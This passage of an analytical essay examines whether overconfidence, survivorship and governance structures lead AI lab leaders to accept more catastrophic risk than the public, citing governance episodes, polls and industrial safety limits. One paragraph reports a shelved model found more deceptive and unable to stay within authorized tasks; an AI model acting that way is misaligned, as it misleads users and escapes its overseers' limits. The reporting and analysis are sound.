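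Chief executives have a harder time learning from experience than store managers do, and Guenzel and Malmendier give four reasons. Big decisions such as acquisitions are rare, and their results are hard to separate from everything else that happens to the company. People also credit themselves with successes and blame failures on circumstances. Finally, people are more overconfident when they feel in control and care about the result, as chief executives usually do.

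### What companies gain from it

Overconfidence seems to help companies most in research. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh found in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives spent 27% more on research and development relative to their assets. Guenzel and Malmendier, who report these estimates, add that the companies obtained 9% to 28% more patents and that other inventors cited each patent 11% to 40% more often. The gains were concentrated in innovative industries. Galasso and Simcoe had found a similar link between overconfidence and patents in 2011, with a stronger effect in more competitive industries. In their model, executives who underestimate the chance of failure are more willing to try something new.

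Overconfident executives may be useful when others are too pessimistic. In data on 118 drug research projects that Guenzel and Malmendier discuss, research managers expected an average output of $77.5 million a year, while investors expected $12.5 million. The true average was $24.4 million. The managers' estimate was more than three times the true figure, but a company that relied on the investors' estimate might have dropped projects worth pursuing.

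Innovative companies appear to recognize this. Li and Tong found more overconfident chief executives in innovative industries than elsewhere, and more of them stayed until they retired, which suggests that their boards were content. But an early version of the study by Banerjee and colleagues, *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), found that promoting a confident executive raised a company's value when the company was mature and low-risk, and made no significant difference at riskier companies. Frontier labs resemble companies full of bold people, which may need a bold leader less than cautious old companies do.

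These studies measure the benefits of overconfidence in patents, sales and share prices, and none of them measures harm to people outside the company. They show that overconfidence helps a company discover things, and a lab leader's admirers could fairly say that AI would have advanced more slowly without it.

### Survivors of a bet on computing power

Only one of the six lab leaders, Kavukcuoglu, was promoted from within. The studies of internal candidates are also about a different job, the top position at listed companies.

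Founders don't have to win a promotion contest to run their companies, but they don't seem to be less overconfident than managers who do. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared professional chief executives of large American companies with founders who still ran theirs. The founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors. They were more likely to forecast earnings that turned out too high, and they held their stock options as if they thought the market undervalued their companies. These companies had already succeeded, so the founders may have been overconfident from the start or may have become so after succeeding against the odds.

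The field of AI has also worked like a promotion contest. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2, a program that predicts text, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Many researchers doubted that so much more computing power would make models much more capable. It did, and people who had staked money or careers on it now run labs. Amodei helped to lead the work on both models, and Liang's hedge fund had bought thousands of AI chips before he founded DeepSeek. People who bet as heavily on other methods, or on this one ten years too early, are mostly missing from the sample of lab leaders.

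Denrell and Fang argue that being right about an extreme outcome isn't strong evidence of good judgment, and may be evidence against it. The argument is weaker here than for a forecaster with one lucky call. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, published measurements showing that models' errors fell in a regular way as computing power grew, so the bet on GPT-3's successors was based on data. The bet also succeeded several times, but each success depended on the same fact about the technology, so being right about five models in a row is closer to one correct prediction than to five.

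Even a leader with good judgment about scale may misjudge danger. A leader who heard for years that her plan wouldn't work, and then saw it work, has learned to discount critics. Some of the critics who now warn her about catastrophe may have entirely different reasons, but they will sound to her like the earlier ones.

A lab's success so far is weak evidence about its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose one leader thinks her lab's work has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Even if the second is right, there is a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. After those ten years, someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance of being right. The store managers stayed overconfident even though they saw their ranking every quarter, and lab leaders have no such ranking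 for catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe proved the first leader wrong, it would be too late for her board to replace her.

Banking offers a partial parallel, because a bank can profit for years from a risk that later ruins it. Enough banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis for economists to study them afterward, and Guenzel and Malmendier cite two such studies. Banks with overconfident chief executives borrowed more before the crisis and were more likely to fail during it. Overconfident chief executives also increased their banks' exposure to real-estate loans by 20 percentage points more than others did, and their banks' shares did 15 points worse between 2007 and 2009. Until 2007, a board comparing results would have had little reason to prefer a cautious chief executive.

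AI labs get some warning from smaller accidents and from safety tests, which can reveal dangerous behavior before a model's release. How much a lab learns from these warnings depends partly on its leader. In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives spend too little on gathering information. An overconfident lab leader would then be less inclined than others to fund safety tests, even though she needs them more.

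## How AI lab leaders keep or lose their posts

The last filter is whether a leader keeps the job. It favors an appetite for risk if leaders who slow down are more likely to lose their posts than leaders who hurry. Outside shareholders cannot vote out the leader of any of the six labs, even if they are impatient with that leader's caution.

| Lab | Who holds the deciding votes | Who can dismiss the leader |
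|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The company's board |
| Anthropic | A trust for most board seats, the founders for the rest | The company's board |
| Google DeepMind | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet's chief executive |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Musk | Nobody without his consent |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Nobody without his consent |

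Investors can still sell their shares, refuse to invest more, or win over employees who own shares. In 2023, pressure from OpenAI's investors and staff helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive days after the board fired him.

### Leaders with a controlling vote

Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's share price fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, while he was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Many chief executives would have lost their jobs, but he cut 11,000 positions and carried on with the project. His majority of the votes would also protect him if he held back a dangerous model for a year.

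Before SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk held less than half of SpaceX's shares but nearly 80% of its votes, and he still controls the company after its listing. Investors have grown used to such terms, and some venture capitalists promise not to replace founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Perhaps only founders with very promising companies can insist on keeping control, but investors have had little reason to refuse them.

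Liang owns a controlling share of DeepSeek, so no investor can remove him, but the Chinese state probably could. In 2020 regulators halted the listing of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them, and Ma later gave up control.

The last filter, removal from the post, hardly affects these three leaders. They are free to be careful, but they can also lead for decades with whatever attitude to risk brought them to the top.

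The head of Google DeepMind has much less protection. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021. If Kavukcuoglu delayed a model that Pichai wanted to release, Pichai could replace him without asking anyone outside Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Page and Brin hold just over half of the votes that elect it. When DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026, Hassabis moved to other senior posts, so the change doesn't show how Alphabet would treat a leader who slowed the lab's work.

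### OpenAI fires Sam Altman

The clearest attempt to remove a lab's leader was by OpenAI's board in November 2023. At the time, the nonprofit's directors had full control of the commercial arm. Microsoft owned 49% of that arm but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a legal study of OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance.

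The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and the management scientist Tasha McCauley. At noon on Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call with all of them except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice before the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

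Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. One investor, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose a large payout. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

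On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Every director except D'Angelo left, two new ones joined, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

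Evidence about the directors' motives came out later. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and setting executives against one another. He also said that a merger discussed after the firing would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim, as Tabios reported, and Altman stayed in his post.

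Fried and Reiter think that the directors were also worried about safety. Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside law firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The law firm worked for the board that took over afterward, so its conclusion isn't definitive, but the dismissal is still poor evidence about Altman's attitude to catastrophic risk. The letter is equally poor evidence about the attitudes of his staff. They had heard almost nothing about the board's reasons and may have signed out of loyalty, anger at the board's behavior or concern for their shares.

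The two issues overlap because a board that wants to limit a leader's risk-taking must be able to trust what she tells it. Directors who learn of a product only after its release, as OpenAI's reportedly did with ChatGPT, can't judge beforehand whether it is safe.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not make the dismissal last, because the company was worth little without its staff and another employer was ready to hire them all. A leader fired for being too cautious probably couldn't count on the same support. Employees loyal to Altman also had a financial reason to want him back, since they owned shares whose value was at risk. To save a leader who had held back a profitable model, employees would have to fight for a decision that was costing them money.

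### OpenAI after the restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI planned to reduce its nonprofit to an ordinary shareholder without control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, insisted that it keep control. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission and the interests of others the company affects. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a commentary by critics of the change, points out that a single special share secures this control. The Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake in the company and still choose the board.

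Outside shareholders also got a little power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. Microsoft initially held 27% of the company and other investors and employees held 47%, so without Microsoft, the others had about 64% of the relevant shares (47/74), just short of two-thirds. Later funding rounds will have changed these proportions, but that hardly matters, because the Foundation can immediately fill an empty seat with anyone it likes.

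On paper, an OpenAI chief executive who delayed a model for safety reasons would be in a strong position. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security matters. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release that Altman has approved, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Axios, he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it before alignment becomes more reliable.

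The directors might not use these powers. Most of them, including Altman, sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

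Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's new directors will try what their predecessors did. They presume that OpenAI picked them partly because it expected them to behave differently. They add that rivals have caught up, so stopping OpenAI would protect the public less than it might have in 2023, and that engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The first reason is a selection effect on the people who oversee the chief executive. Of the four directors who fired Altman, all but D'Angelo have lost their seats, and their successors know it.

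The executives around Altman have changed too. Brockman, who quit in protest at Altman's dismissal, now runs OpenAI's daily operations after several senior colleagues left, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary based on reporting by The Verge.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders designed the company's governance structure before OpenAI's crisis. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. To remove Amodei against the votes of the other three directors, the trustees would need all four of theirs to vote together, and would have to replace any who refused.

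The trust's directors might not have been able to dismiss the chief executive in the weeks before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the other six directors had split evenly, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, unless the board made him stand aside. The trust also hasn't always chosen outsiders. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, among its appointees in April 2026, although by October she held one of the seats filled by ordinary shareholders.

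The trust was also weak by design, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Its legal designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic has never published the figure. Fried and Reiter call this provision a "kill switch" and think it sensible, because independent guardians can do harm as well as good. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights, and a later owner introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, including OpenAI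 and Anthropic, so nobody can say how often they fail.

When the company listed on the stock market, the founders gained 50.1% of the general votes through one special share that they own jointly. These votes let them elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, and Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98% of her shares and keep her say. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

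Ordinary shareholders therefore can't punish Amodei for slowing down. The trust can still act against him, but Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The worry before the listing was that investors would strip an overly cautious trust of its power, but now insiders could do so to keep a leader they liked. OpenAI's employees had no such formal power in 2023, but they still succeeded in getting Altman reinstated.

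Much depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Christiano was one of the original five trustees. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

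Amodei's greater job security doesn't protect Anthropic from competition. Fried and Reiter note that the company used to pause work on a model that it judged dangerous, but announced in February 2026 that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a model as good or better. They blame competition for the change.

### When cautious staff leave

Employees who think a lab is reckless have good reasons to quit, but if enough of them do, the remaining staff will be less worried on average than the original staff was, even if nobody changes their mind.

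Suppose that a lab's employees put the probability of catastrophe at 10% on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and that everyone whose estimate is above 15% resigns. About 16% of them leave, and the average among the rest falls to 8.6%. If those who resigned start their own lab, its average will be 17.6%. In the old lab, the share of employees who put the probability above 12% falls from 34% to 22%, so a worried colleague finds fewer allies. If the next leader is promoted from within, she will also come from this less worried group.

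People concerned with safety have left OpenAI more than once. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led a team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on long-term AI safety had gone by August.

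OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed most of his family's wealth was at stake. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public, and he kept his shares. Until then, the practice discouraged anyone who needed the money from leaving and speaking out.

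Fried and Reiter count the departures of Sutskever and Murati among the harmful effects of the 2023 dismissal. If the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI safer, it may have done the opposite. But both founded new companies, and ambition or a wish for independence could explain their departures just as well as fear.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, where many of the people worried about OpenAI had gone. Axios reports that his post accusing frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic but publicly supported him and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

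His choice suggests that the simple model exaggerates the effect. An employee who puts the danger at 10% may stay because she thinks she can reduce it, while a less worried colleague may leave because nobody listens to him. If so, the people who leave are those who have given up on changing the lab, and they aren't always the most frightened. People can also come back. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned five years later as a director who can help block a release.

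### The threat to quit

Labs can't easily replace their best researchers, so a threat to leave can check a careless leader. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls an expert's guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but top researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. The investor argues that researchers are closer to the technology than their bosses and have less pride at stake, so they may notice dangers sooner and give up more to prevent them.

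Staff have used this power to restrain a company before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire.

A threat to quit works best when most of the staff join in. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman, whereas the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety made up only about 4%. They could not have halted the company without persuading many colleagues whose work and wealth depended on releasing products. As the Brookings article concedes, no single employee may be able to stop a release, and leaders control the budgets for training. When cautious researchers do quit, fewer remain to make the next threat.

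The threat of staff leaving can discourage a leader from hurrying, since she may lose her most careful employees, but it can also discourage caution. If a board stopped a promising project, the engineers who wanted to continue could take it to a rival or start a company, so a leader who slows down may lose her most eager staff.

Researchers may not keep this power for long. If a lab succeeds in using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic plans to, it will need fewer people to build its next model. Researchers' threats to leave will then matter less, just as the models become more dangerous.

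## Do lab leaders accept more catastrophic risk than the public?

If selection favored people with an appetite for risk, lab leaders should accept a higher chance of catastrophe than the public does. No published study seems to have asked both groups the same question, so the evidence is indirect. Amodei has put the risk as high as 25% and Musk as high as 20%, and both keep building, while most Americans want AI to slow down. This suggests a difference but doesn't establish one, because a person can expect a 25% risk without finding it acceptable, and wanting AI to slow down doesn't show how much risk a person would take.

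### What leaders have said

Amodei gave his 25% at an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, after the interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. Axios took the question to be about AI destroying humanity, but his phrase, "really, really badly", could also cover a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survive. He gave no time period. A June 2025 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series had put his range at 10% to 25%.

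Musk's 20% was also an upper figure, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists estimates by well-known people, gives his range as 10% to 30%. The definition of doom can change the number greatly. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in those ten years at 20%.

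Altman and Hassabis have given no firm number for the risk of catastrophe. In 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In September 2026, he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Hassabis told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a number would imply a precision nobody has, but that the risk was probably not negligible.

Heads of large technology companies have tended to sound calmer. In 2017 Zuckerberg called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, puts the probability of doomsday below 0.01%. Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" but added that the higher it gets, the more likely people are to unite to prevent a catastrophe. But in 2026 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta joined Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in signing an open letter that warned of AI-designed bioweapons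 and asked for more safeguards, according to a later Axios *Behind the Curtain* column.

The founders of specialist labs have been among the most worried about AI's dangers. This is hard to explain if selection simply favors people who see little danger. In that case, these founders should be the least worried, since they chose this work when few others would.

The companies' business needs could explain part of the difference. Google and Meta have other businesses that a scare about AI could hurt, whereas a young lab needs investors to believe that its technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning about extinction conveys that. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% weeks before the company's stock-market listing, and Axios reported that many people took this for "fear marketing". Business needs can't be the whole explanation, because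 Altman and Musk were discussing the danger in private emails in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell.

### What leaders have done

A leader's decisions can show roughly where her acceptance threshold lies. If she takes a step she thinks carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, her threshold for that step is at least 5%, and if she refuses a step at 10%, it is at most 10%. But outsiders rarely know how risky she thought a step was. Her p(doom) is a different estimate, because it covers everything anyone might do with AI over many years, while she decides about one model at a time.

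OpenAI's leaders refused one such step in 2026, when they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. It had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. So there is some level of risk that OpenAI's leaders won't accept. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

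On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each lab have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web. Taken literally, that is a very low tolerance for one kind of catastrophe, but they give up little by taking this position until other labs agree to the limits.

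*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies were already calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. Meanwhile, the labs kept racing, and Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause.

If a lab leader believes that somebody else would build the technology anyway, she could consistently ask for a limit on all labs and refuse to slow down alone. Her conduct in a race then doesn't show how much risk she would accept if she could stop all the labs at once.

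### How likely the public thinks disaster is

The share of people who expect AI to be catastrophic ranges from about a quarter to more than half, depending on the question. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). That month, one in four Australians told Roy Morgan (2025) that AI posed a risk of extinction within two decades. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters for The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

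Public First asked a similar question for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026, in the week of the argument over Hubinger's warning. About 17% of Americans thought that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. The first two groups make up the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, gives the fullest account in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026).

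These percentages are shares of respondents, so we can't compare them directly with Amodei's 25%, which is a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might well call it a moderate risk because the outcome is so severe. Amodei could answer "not likely" to YouGov's question and "large risk" to Public First's without contradicting himself.

Questions about concern are vaguer still. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of a 2023 poll, pointed out that "How concerned are you?" may measure how probable people think an outcome is or how they feel about it given that probability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of them may think the chance is tiny but find the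 outcome terrible. Answers also vary with politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but hardly moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to almost the same question from people who came to a Harvard talk on the subject, with a median of around 50% before the talk. People who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most, so they can't represent the public. Amodei's 25% is five times the median researcher's answer, so his willingness to build AI doesn't seem to come from seeing less danger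 than other experts do.

### How fast the public wants AI to advance

Americans agree more about speed. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. When Quinnipiac offered four options that month, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans likewise want to slow AI down but not stop it.

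Earlier polls had similar results. Pew found in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed. That year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built or should not be built until scientists could show that it was safe.

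A person can want AI to slow down without thinking about extinction. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Fear of extinction also doesn't always affect what people do. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and in YouGov's October survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks how believing in doom affects people who carry on as before.

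One person's use of a chatbot barely changes the chance of extinction, so it doesn't show that she accepts the risk. The head of a lab can make a weaker version of this argument. Her decisions do affect the risk, but rivals would limit how much she could reduce it by stopping.

### How much risk the public would accept

Polls provide less evidence on the most relevant question, whether people would accept more risk to lead in AI. In a Public First poll, 43% of Americans said they would let the United States fall behind other countries in AI to make systems safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. A large minority therefore agrees with the lab leaders' usual argument, at least about competition between countries. When asked about a pause in development, 48% supported one and 31% wanted development to continue.

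In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. However, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some may want the standards because they don't trust those leaders to judge the danger. Someone willing to accept a 2% risk could still want to stop a company that claims its risk is 2%, because they doubt the company's estimate.

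The closest thing to a figure for the risk the public will accept comes from an Australian survey of 933 people. In it, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which carries about a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, according to University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Fewer people might have chosen this standard if the question had mentioned a trade-off, such as a ten-year wait for better cancer treatments.

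### Why people accept less risk when it is imposed

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits. Some were voluntary, such as skiing and hunting, and others were hard to avoid, such as using electric power. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Starr assumed that people accept any risk they put up with, but a family living beside a power station may be unable to afford to move.

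The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards instead. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two groups of qualities that shaped their ratings. People dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, could kill many at once and exposed them without their choice. They also worried about hazards that were new, invisible or poorly understood. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did.

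An AI catastrophe is dreadful and unfamiliar in these ways, but less so to the head of a lab, who chose the work, understands the technology better than most people and has some control over it. She could therefore accept more risk than a bystander with the same temperament, and lose that tolerance if she became a bystander herself. Her tolerance would then be an effect of her position, and the filters needn't have selected for it. A lab leader also both takes the risk and exposes others to it. Axios illustrates these two choices by asking readers whether they would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and then whether they would build one and let others on.

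Almost everyone else bears the risk without choosing it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk, and AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care when others bear the consequences.

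### A comparison with industrial safety

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, normally considers an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for a member of the public when someone else imposes it. The limit for workers, who chose their jobs, is 1 in 1,000. The regulator regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

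Suppose that Amodei's 25% is the chance that everyone dies over the next 20 years, and that the danger is the same each year. If h is the annual risk, the chance of surviving all 20 years is (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.75, so

h = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 1.4%.

That is some 140 times the British limit. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe | Period | Annual risk | Multiple of the 1-in-10,000 limit |
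|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 years | 1.4% | 140 |
| 25% | 75 years | 0.4% | 38 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.0% | 105 |
| 10% | 20 years | 0.5% | 53 |
| 1% | 20 years | 0.05% | 5 |

The third row matches Hubinger's estimate, which did specify a time period. To stay within the limit for 20 years, the total risk would have to be no more than about 0.2%. Even someone who considers Amodei far too pessimistic might put the risk higher than that.

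The two numbers aren't fully comparable, partly because Amodei may have included disasters that most people would survive. His 25% is also a guess, whereas engineers can estimate a chemical plant's risk from past accidents. The British limit covers the risk that one site adds, while his figure covers AI as a whole, including his rivals' models. AI might also save lives. A person in Britain has roughly a 1% chance of dying in any given year, mostly from disease. If AI cured nearly every disease, the lives saved could offset much of a 1.4% annual risk for people alive today, especially the old and the sick.

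In another respect, the comparison understates the AI risk, because the 1-in-10,000 limit applies to each individual's risk and doesn't account for how many people die together. For an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people, the regulator's limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1.4% annual risk is about 70 times that limit, and the accident would kill 160 million times as many people.

Nobody has set an official limit on catastrophic risk from AI. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated that, if companies and governments took no further precautions, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least that chance of causing a catastrophe, with AI's most hazardous capabilities at 21.5%. But a catastrophe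 was defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements about how society should set limits, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts supported a line above which a risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which it needs no further action (0.91). Between the two, they wanted companies to keep adding safeguards unless the costs were grossly disproportionate (0.90), much as the British rules require. The reported results don't include a probability that the experts endorsed for either line.

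The experts were lukewarm about every method of choosing a threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and weighing costs against benefits 0.59. Starr's method, which infers acceptable risk from the dangers people tolerate in everyday life, scored −0.02. The experts most strongly rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set the thresholds, which scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. They also worried that companies might downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

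### What a social planner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider how much risk would be reasonable for a benevolent planner who decides on humanity's behalf and has no company to run. The planner can allow or forbid an AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. If she forbids it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year with no added danger. If she allows it, everyone dies immediately with probability p. Otherwise, consumption grows much faster, for example by 30% a year.

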